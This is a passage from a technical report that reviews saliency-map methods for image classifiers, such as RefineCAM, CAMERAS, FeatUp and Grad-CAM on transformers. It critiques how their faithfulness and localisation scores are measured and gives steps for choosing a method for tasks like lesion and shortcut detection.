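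Removing the noise raised the share inside the box from 0.51 to 0.65 but left insertion minus deletion almost unchanged. As in Akter and colleagues' brain scans, localisation improved greatly but faithfulness did not.

FG-CAM's score barely changed with the resolution of the grid, at 0.51 for 14×14, 0.50 for 28×28, 0.49 for 56×56 and 0.52 for full image resolution. Qiu and colleagues present this stability as a strength, and it shows that the extra detail did no harm. But it is weak evidence that the detail is correct, because deletion scores hardly change when cells get smaller, even for a perfect map.

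FG-CAM also carries over errors in the values it starts from. On the network with the blind strip, it would pass Grad-CAM's false importance back to the pixels and show the irrelevant animal in more detail. Starting from HiResCAM's values should avoid this particular error.

### RefineCAM

RefineCAM, which Domeniconi and colleagues introduced in 2026, is the simplest way to combine layers:

1. Make a class activation map from the chosen shallow layer and from each selected deeper layer, using any CAM method.
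2. Enlarge all the maps to the size of the image.
3. Multiply them pixel by pixel.
4. Rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1.

If M₁ is the map from the shallow layer and Mₙ is the map from the deepest one, then

RefineCAM = M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ

A pixel stays bright only if it is bright in every map. The deep maps suppress the fence behind the dog, and the shallow map supplies the dog's outline.

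Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet images with three convolutional networks and Swin-Tiny, a transformer. They compared the ARCC scores of five CAM methods before and after refinement. Two of these methods have not come up earlier in this report. ShapleyCAM uses an idea from game theory to choose its weights, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map.

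| Method | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | VGG11 | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
| LayerCAM | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Score-CAM | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

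Refinement raised 13 of the 20 scores. It helped four of the five methods on each convolutional network but only Score-CAM on Swin-Tiny, and it made Guided Grad-CAM worse on all four networks. The best score on VGG11 was 0.54, from DeepLIFT, a backpropagation method that RefineCAM can't refine.

### Is RefineCAM better than an ordinary map?

The "before" scores in this table come from shallowest-layer maps, which hardly anyone uses. In Englebert and colleagues' experiment, the shallowest VGG-16 layer scored 0.26 and the last layer 0.42, so a method could improve greatly on the shallow map and still be worse than an ordinary last-layer map. RefineCAM already computes a deep-layer map as part of the product, so including that map in the comparison would have taken little extra work.

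ARCC also gives higher scores to small or dark maps, and multiplying maps makes them darker. A pixel at half the maximum brightness in each of four maps has a value of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, in the product, while a pixel at full brightness in all four stays at 1. RefineCAM would therefore tend to improve the Complexity part of ARCC even if it added no information.

This matters in Domeniconi and colleagues' own data. They compared the product of N maps with the maps' geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product. Taking the root makes a map brighter without changing the ranking of its pixels, so both versions must have the same ROAD score. Yet the product had the higher ARCC for four of the five methods, including Grad-CAM++ (0.63 against 0.57) and Score-CAM (0.70 against 0.64). This advantage can only come from Complexity and Coherency, the two parts of ARCC that don't test whether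 the map highlights the right pixels.

The size of the advantage is uncertain because that comparison used only 100 images and its scores don't match the main results. Refined Grad-CAM++ averages 0.63 here, compared with 0.38 over the four networks in the main table. The gap is too big to be chance, so something else about the two experiments probably differed.

We can't tell how much of the improvement in the main table is due to darkening, because the paper doesn't list the ROAD scores of the refined maps separately. If ROAD rose, RefineCAM improved the ranking of the pixels, but if it stayed the same, the higher ARCC mostly reflects darker maps.

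The product also can't restore a region that one layer missed, as Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge. For example, values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0 multiply to 0. This could hide the kind of shortcut that people use these maps to find. If a network recognises huskies by smooth snow, the deep layers may mark the snow, but a shallow layer that responds mainly to edges may leave it dark. RefineCAM would then show a sharp outline of the dog and no snow.

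Poly-CAM divides by the block average, which reduces this risk because a weakly marked block keeps its share. Without that division, Poly-CAM is almost the same calculation as RefineCAM, and that version's maps shrank to eyes and beaks.

### Several sizes of the same image

*CAMERAS*, by Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, gets its detail from the last layer by enlarging the image. A ResNet's final grid is 7×7 for an image 224 pixels wide and about 32×32 for one 1,000 pixels wide. The method runs the network on several copies of the image, from 224 to about 1,000 pixels wide, and skips any size at which the predicted label changes. At each remaining size, it records the last layer's feature maps and gradients and resizes them to match the original image. It then averages the feature maps and the gradients separately across these sizes, multiplies the two averages position by position, and adds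 up the results.

The multiplication resembles HiResCAM's, so each position has its own weight. Averaging over sizes smooths out some of the gradient noise, which Grad-CAM reduces by averaging over positions.

Jalwana and colleagues mainly tested localisation, using the pointing game. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs, CAMERAS got 94.2% right with a ResNet-50, against 90.4% for Grad-CAM. With VGG-16, it got 86.2%, slightly below Grad-CAM's 86.6%. Always choosing the centre of the photograph would get 69.6%. The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel, so it can't show whether the finer detail is right.

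They therefore introduced a score called positive map density. It multiplies the image by the map, as Average Drop does, and divides the resulting class probability by the map's average brightness. CAMERAS scored 3.20 on the ResNet and Grad-CAM scored 2.33. But the division strongly favours dark maps. A map with one bright pixel has an average brightness of 1/50,176 in a 224×224 image. Even if the network gave the class a probability of only 0.001, chance level for 1,000 classes, the map would score about 50.

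It is also unclear how well a CAMERAS map explains the classifier's decision, which was made on the 224-pixel image. Most of the map's detail comes from the network's responses to larger copies, where an object fills more of the grid and the network may recognise it by different features. Jalwana and colleagues argue that enlarging a finer grid must give a smaller error. This is true if every image size provides a sample of the same underlying map, but the network's responses may change as the image grows.

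### Sharpening the features

*FEATUP* (2024) sharpens the feature maps before the class activation map is made. It shifts, zooms and flips the image slightly, and runs the network on each version. An edge that falls inside one cell in one version may fall in the neighbouring cell in another, so the differences between the feature maps contain information about where things are within a cell. FeatUp then trains a small network to produce high-resolution features that reproduce all the low-resolution ones after the same transformations and a suitable blur.

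One version of FeatUp trains a small network once on many images. The network fills in each pixel from nearby features, giving more weight to those whose pixels look similar to it in the photograph. The other version trains a new network for each image, with the pixels' positions and colours as input.

Its developers tested both on a vision transformer, enlarging the features from 14×14 to 224×224. They kept the highest-scoring half of the pixels in each map, blurred the rest and measured the Average Drop, where lower is better. All methods keep the same number of pixels in this version of the test, so broad maps have no advantage.

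| Source of the map | Average Drop |
|---|---|
| Original 14×14 features | 10.69% |
| The same features, enlarged by interpolation | 10.24% |
| FeatUp, trained once | 9.83% |
| FeatUp, trained for each image | 8.84% |
| A larger input image | 13.66% |

FeatUp did better than the low-resolution map, and this comparison does include an ordinary map. But the gain is small, and ordinary interpolation accounts for about half of it in the version trained once. The poor result for a larger image suggests caution about CAMERAS, although it averages over several image sizes and uses a different kind of network.

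Both versions of FeatUp use information from the photograph as well as from the classifier. If the network used only the centre of a mole, FeatUp might still extend the map's colour to the mole's edge, because the pixels inside the mole look alike. A dermatologist could then think that the network had examined the border, when the sharp edge actually came from the photograph. The soft edge of an ordinary map doesn't come from the classifier either, but from interpolation.

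### Making maps coarser, or smaller

The opposite experiment starts with an ordinary map and removes detail. Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues did this in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (August 2026), while looking for explanations that could run on small, cheap chips. They trained a compact network that classified skin lesions with 67% accuracy, and tested 67 ways of simplifying its class activation maps on 2,004 images.

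Micro-CAM, one of the methods, has a resolution setting from 1 to 10. Lowering it from 10 to 1 reduced the composite fidelity score from 0.94 to 0.05, while stability rose from 0.82 to a perfect 1.0. The stability score measures how similar a map remains after a small shift of the image and added noise.

| Setting | Actual grid | Composite fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | 7×7 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
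| 6 | 6×6 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 4×4 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 1 | A single value | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The network's last layer has only 7×7 cells, so settings above 7 add nothing. At setting 1, the map has the same value everywhere. It is perfectly stable because it contains no information. Dehghani and colleagues therefore warn against using stability alone.

The composite score is relative, so its fall from 0.94 to 0.05 does not mean that nearly all faithfulness was lost. It combines insertion, deletion and a related removal test, each rescaled so that the worst of the 67 settings gets 0 and the best gets 1. On the original scale, the deletion score rose from 0.97 to 1.37 and the insertion score fell from 2.00 to 1.44. These scores can exceed 1 because they use raw class scores instead of probabilities. The 6×6 map's insertion score was as good as the 7×7 map's, so its lower composite score comes from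 the deletion test, the removal test or both.

The experiment shows that a map can become too coarse to be useful, but not whether a map finer than 7×7 would be more faithful, because none of the 67 settings was finer. The removal tests also worked in blocks of 16×16 pixels, which would have hidden most of the benefit of finer detail.

Making a map more compact didn't make it more faithful either. When Dehghani and colleagues kept only the brightest 4% of the cells, fidelity fell to 0.45. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* reports a similar result for a sign-language network. Grad-CAM++ produced compact maps that closely followed the fingers, while Grad-CAM's maps covered the whole hand and some of the background, but Grad-CAM scored better on both insertion and deletion. The researchers attribute this to the network combining evidence from the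 whole hand, some of which the compact maps left out.

### No scores against a known answer

All of these results come from localisation or from tests that alter the image. None of the papers on Poly-CAM, FG-CAM, RefineCAM, CAMERAS or FeatUp reports MIN or EMD against a ground-truth map. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues compared thirteen methods, but not these five or LayerCAM. Domeniconi and colleagues came closest by running LayerCAM on constructed images with known answers, but they used the results only to judge the scores and didn't publish LayerCAM's similarity to the correct maps. They tested RefineCAM only on ImageNet, although their constructed images were also suitable.

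This gap is important because MIN, unlike deletion, is sensitive to detail. The 4-pixel cells of a 56×56 grid are small enough that cell size no longer limits the MIN of a 10×10 object. A method that places its detail correctly could therefore improve its MIN several times over, while one that sharpens the wrong edges would gain little.

A fair test would include the ordinary last-layer map from the same network and compute MIN before and after averaging the maps over the large cells. This would separate the effect of finer detail from the effect of choosing better regions.

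The test would also need a control for edges, made by multiplying the ordinary last-layer map by the output of an edge detector. This control would look sharp, but all of its extra detail would come from the image. If a method scored no higher than the control, the test would provide no evidence that the method's extra detail came from the network.

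## Choosing an explanation method for a given job

Anyone who needs to explain a particular classifier has to test a few methods on it, because most of the newer methods have no published MIN or EMD scores and the existing rankings often disagree. How much testing is needed depends on what the map is for, since some jobs need only a coarse map and others need detail that no method has been shown to get right.

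### Six steps

1. State the question that the map has to answer. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not Shih-tzu?" and "Why dog?". The right map can be different for each.
2. Compare the likely evidence with a grid cell. If the evidence is narrower than a cell, the map can show roughly where it is but not its shape.
3. Shortlist two or three methods that suit the network. If it ends in average pooling and one linear layer, include CAM at the last layer, because its cells add up to the class score (apart from the bias). If it ends in one fully connected layer without pooling, include HiResCAM. For small evidence, add the plain gradient and a finer method such as LayerCAM or FG-CAM.
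4. Train the same network design on constructed images, with shapes about as big as the real evidence, and compute MIN and EMD. Score a uniform map and an edge detector too, and repeat the test with random weights in the network.
5. Go back to the real network and real images. Hide the regions that each map ranks highest, using at least two fills, and compare the result with hiding regions at random.
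6. Report both scores, along with the normalisation.

The main weakness of step 4 is that it tests the method on a network nobody will use. It can rule out a method that fails even when the answer is known, but a method that passes may still fail on the real network, so step 5 is necessary.

### Which of two large objects?

Suppose a ResNet-50 gives the label "husky" to a photograph of a dog next to a sledge, each more than 80 pixels wide. Both objects cover several 32-pixel cells, so an ordinary last-layer map has enough resolution. The user can add up the raw contributions, from before ReLU and rescaling, in the cells over each object.

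The same can be done for a rival class. Subtracting one class's map from another's divides the difference between the two scores exactly among the cells, apart from the biases. The numbers might look like this:

| | Dog | Sledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to "husky" | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Contribution to "malamute" | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The dog explains most of the "husky" score. But the dog looks almost as much like a malamute, and the sledge accounts for two thirds of the gap between the two breeds' scores. Someone who asked only "Why husky?" would conclude that the network relied mainly on the dog, and would miss the sledge's role in the choice between breeds.

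A finer grid would add little here. The bigger risk is that cells near the boundary respond to both objects, especially if the objects touch. A simple check is to cover each object in turn and run the network again.

### A lesion 10 pixels wide

A 10×10-pixel lesion fills about a tenth of a 32×32-pixel cell in a last-layer map, so the map cannot outline the lesion, and its MIN cannot exceed about 0.10 even if the map is perfectly faithful.

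The user may not need an outline, though. If a doctor has already marked the lesion, the most direct way to test whether the network used it is to hide the lesion and see whether the score falls. A coarse map is still useful for checking whether the network relied on something elsewhere in the scan.

Checking whether the network used the lesion's border requires a map with much smaller cells. A 56×56 grid has 4-pixel cells, so the lesion is only two or three cells across, barely enough to separate the border from the middle. The constructed images should have labels that depend only on the border, such as smooth or jagged. Otherwise a method could score well by highlighting the whole shape.

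Another option is to enlarge the input. Medical scans often have far more pixels than the 224×224 that many networks accept, so the lesion may be tiny only because the software shrank the scan. At 448×448, the same lesion would be 20 pixels wide and fill 39% of a cell. At 896×896, it would be 40 pixels wide, wider than a cell. But the network would probably need retraining at the new size, and the map would then explain the new network instead of the old one.

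### A suspected shortcut

To check whether a classifier relies on a mark in the corner of an X-ray, the user should ignore localisation scores and choose a method whose values add up to the class score, because faithfulness matters more here than agreement with the object. A coarse grid is good enough if the mark is at least a cell or two away from the lungs. RefineCAM is risky because it can erase evidence that one layer missed.

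The constructed images should contain a shortcut too. The researcher can stamp a small mark on the training images of one class, train the network, and then remove the mark from test images to confirm that the network uses it. A suitable method should then highlight the mark. On the real images, the researcher can cover the mark where it appears and paste it where it doesn't. If the predictions follow the mark, the network uses it, even if the map doesn't highlight it.

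Saliency maps show where the evidence is but not what it is, so they may not reveal a shortcut that is in the same place as the object. If a network recognises a growth by a dye that doctors injected around it, the correct map highlights the growth and its surroundings, but a map for a network that recognises the growth itself could look the same. The user would have to change the colour of the image to tell these networks apart.

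### Confident predictions in colonoscopy

In *endoExplain*, a recent audit of colonoscopy classifiers, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) identified dye as a likely problem. They trained a network to detect polyps, which are growths on the bowel wall, then drew five kinds of class activation map for 1,000 other images in which the polyp was outlined. For the 172 images that the network scored at least 0.90, they checked whether each map's brightest pixel was inside the polyp. They repeated this on the same 172 images with nine networks in all, from three designs and three random seeds.

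| Method | Peak outside the polyp | Range over nine networks |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 4.1% | 4.1–25.0% |
| HiResCAM | 5.8% | 2.3–65.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 50.6% | 10.5–93.0% |
| XGrad-CAM | 54.7% | 20.3–59.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 62.2% | 13.4–98.3% |
| Always the centre of the image | 47.1% | – |
| Random values | 82.6% | – |

Resolution can't explain these differences. Random peaks missed the polyp about 83% of the time, so the polyps covered about 17% of the image on average. In a 256×256 image, that is a square about 100 pixels wide, or three cells across.

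The choice of layer probably matters more. The main network, an EfficientNet-B0, normally ends in average pooling and one linear layer, which means Grad-CAM and HiResCAM would produce identical maps at the layer just before the pooling. Their results were very different, so the maps almost certainly came from an earlier layer, where the gradients vary from cell to cell. Someone who finds a large gap between these two methods on such a network should first check which layer the software used.

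Eigen-CAM has the best result in the table, but it doesn't explain the prediction. It shows the strongest pattern in the feature maps without using the class, so its map for "polyp" is the same as its map for "no polyp". It can highlight a polyp because the polyp stands out in those feature maps, whether or not the polyp raised the class score.

The deletion test didn't identify a best method either. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco removed the top 20% of pixels from each of the 172 images, which lowered the network's raw score by an average of 0.52 to 1.69, depending on the method. Removing the same number of pixels at random lowered it by 1.91, so all five methods failed a test they would have seemed to pass without this comparison.

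The audit also showed that the network had probably learned to recognise the dye. Of the 155 polyps in its ordinary test set, 149 had been lifted with dyed fluid before removal. The network found 98% of those but only two of the other six. All 18 of its false alarms were images of dyed tissue where a polyp had already been cut out. A faithful map of this network might well peak outside an undyed polyp, and a faithful map could likewise peak outside the brain tumours that Akter and colleagues studied.

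The audit can show that a network may not have used the lesion even when its prediction is confident and the map is convincing, but it can't show which of the five maps was most faithful.

### Grad-CAM on satellite images

Grad-CAM scored poorly on the synthetic textures of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, but it had the highest average score in a study of satellite and aerial images. In *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) compared five methods on three datasets, using ResNets that label the types of land in each image. The average covers ten scores, two for each of five properties: faithfulness, localisation, robustness to noise, simplicity, and sensitivity to changes in the network's weights or the target class.

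These are three of the scores, averaged over the datasets. Higher is better in each column.

| Method | Faithfulness Estimate | IROF | Top pixels inside the right type of land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Occlusion | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| LRP | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Random map | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

The last column shows how much this test differs from the one on textures. Half of a random map's top pixels fell on the right type of land, so each type covered about half of the image on average. A coarse map suits areas this large. A standard ResNet reduces the 120×120-pixel images in two of the datasets to a 4×4 grid, which would be far too coarse for small shapes but can be adequate for a forest.

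The studies also differed in their networks and in the methods they compared with Grad-CAM. On an ordinary ResNet, Grad-CAM's cells add up to the class score, but on the networks in the texture study they don't necessarily. Klotz and colleagues left out guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, two of the methods that beat Grad-CAM on most of the textures.

Finally, the texture study compared each map with a known answer, while the satellite study had none. Most of the satellite study's ten scores don't measure faithfulness. Grad-CAM came second on one of the two that do and tied for first on the other. A random map had the best result on one robustness score for two datasets and on one sensitivity score for all three. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Grad-CAM can be a good choice for large regions on a ResNet and a bad one for small shapes on a different kind of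 network.

Klotz and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM as a general baseline, partly because it took 0.12 seconds per explanation, compared with 28.6 seconds for LIME. They also recommend the robustness and sensitivity scores because these behaved most consistently in their tests, but they acknowledge that a reliable score isn't necessarily valid.

Simplicity scores can be misleading for images like a picture almost entirely covered by forest. For that picture, an occlusion map that marked all the trees scored 0.08, while an LRP map that marked one small area scored 0.47. Klotz and colleagues consider the LRP map misleading despite its better score.

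### The same methods on other networks

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues compared eleven methods on three networks in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026). The networks are a ResNet-50, a vision transformer (ViT), and a transformer version of the image half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. The two transformers keep a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch of the image. The table gives each method's average rank over six scores on ImageNet photographs, where 1 is best and 11 is worst.

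| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 4.50 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.83 | 8.67 | 8.17 |
| Plain gradient | 9.50 | 8.33 | 7.67 |

Guided backpropagation was the best of the eleven methods on the ResNet and the worst on the ViT. Its rank changed because it differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU steps. These transformers use a smoother function instead, so the method gives the same result as the plain gradient. Its insertion and deletion scores on both transformers matched the plain gradient's to three decimal places.

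The ranking of methods also depends on which score is used. On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of all eleven methods (0.63) and the worst deletion score (0.17). The average rank hides this disagreement. It also counts one result twice, because two of the six scores are identical for every method on ImageNet.

Changing the images also had a large effect. On ten medical datasets, again with ResNet-50 networks, Grad-CAM's average rank was between 5.67 and 8.50, always worse than its 4.50 on photographs. Two of those networks gave nearly every image the same label, so their results mean little, but Grad-CAM also ranked worse with the other eight.

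Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested thirteen methods on eight networks and reached a similar conclusion. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not carry over reliably to transformers. Class activation methods had the best localisation scores on most networks when a box marked the object, but a stricter test with exact outlines showed that much of this lead was due to the boxes being easy to hit.

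### What changes for transformers

Grad-CAM treats a transformer's tokens as the cells of a grid. Patch size sets the resolution, so a 224×224 image gives a 14×14 grid with 16-pixel patches and a 7×7 grid with 32-pixel patches. A plain ViT has the same number of patches in every layer so, unlike in a ResNet, using an earlier layer doesn't produce a finer map. Some newer designs, such as Swin, have finer grids in their early layers.

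ViTs add another way to choose the wrong layer. Many compute the class score from one extra token, the class token, which collects information from the patches. After the last attention step, the patch tokens no longer affect the score and their gradients are zero, so the map has to come from before that step. Even there, each patch token may contain information from anywhere in the image, because attention combines distant patches. A bright cell is therefore weaker evidence about that part of the image than in a convolutional network.

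Attention rollout is a method made for transformers. It combines the attention tables of all the layers, where A is one layer's table and I stands for the information that skips the layer:

new R = ½ (A + I) × previous R

Rollout uses the class token's row of the final R as its map. Nishankar and colleagues found these maps stable but poor at locating objects. The formula doesn't include the class, so rollout, like Eigen-CAM, can't be used to explain why a model predicted husky rather than Shih-tzu.

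Even two transformers of the same design can produce maps of very different quality. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) examines maps made by applying a ViT's final classification step to each patch. Most versions of the network scored above 97 for map quality. One version, trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, scored 6.4, although it labelled 92.4% of the images correctly. Its maps were in effect inverted. The constructed-image test should therefore copy the real network's training procedure as well as its design. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that using a larger network does not reliably improve map quality either.

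### The maps people prefer

A map also has to make sense to the people who use it. In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected 633,000 ratings from 24 people for the PASTA project. The people rated explanations from 20 methods, some of which list concepts instead of colouring the image. For one question, they rated from 1 to 5 how well an explanation matched the way they would explain the label.

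| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 3.50 | 2.28 | – |
| HiResCAM | 3.28 | 2.03 | 2.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 2.63 | 2.40 |
| Eigen-CAM | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.27 |
| LIME | 2.51 | 3.00 | 2.75 |

The ratings depended as much on the network as on the method. FullGrad, which combines gradients from the input and the network's inner layers, had the highest rating on the ResNet-50 and one of the lowest on the ViT.

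A gap of 0.06 between two methods' ratings in the table could easily be chance. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should produce the same maps at the last layer of a ResNet-50, and their measured faithfulness and concentration were the same to two decimal places, but their ratings still differed by that much.

People's ratings of the maps barely correlated with faithfulness. Their correlation with a score based on ROAD was 0.03, and the highest correlation with any of the four faithfulness scores was 0.11. Raters also slightly preferred maps that spread over more of the image. All 24 raters lived in India and were aged 19 to 37, so other groups might have different preferences.

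PASTA can therefore help to choose between two methods that have already passed the faithfulness tests, or to decide how to display a map, but it can't replace those tests.

### Signs of a bad choice

A good MIN with a poor EMD means that most of the map is right but the rest is far from where it belongs. In a 128×128 image, a MIN of 0.80 and an EMD of 0.10 mean that the misplaced fifth of the map is about 90 pixels off. The cause might be a second bright region on the other side of the image, which could lead a user to suspect a shortcut that doesn't exist. Faint haze can also produce this pattern, though it is usually closer to where it belongs.

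A poor MIN with a good EMD means the map is close to the evidence but doesn't match its shape. With a MIN of 0.10 and an EMD of 0.05, the misplaced part is about 10 pixels away on average. Large cells are the most likely cause, which the user can check by averaging both maps over those cells. If MIN is still low after averaging, the map may have one blob between several objects or cover only an outline.

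Good scores on both MIN and EMD mean little if the method scores just as well when the network's weights are random, or if an edge detector scores nearly as well. A method can also depend on the weights but ignore the class, as Eigen-CAM does. To detect this, the researcher can make images with two shapes that support different classes and draw a map for each class. If the two maps are the same, the method can't explain why the network chose one class over the other.

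The test report should let readers recognise these patterns. It should state the layer, its grid size, how the software treated negative values, whether each map summed to 1, and whether EMD was divided by the image's diagonal. It should also give the score of a uniform map and the highest MIN the grid allows.
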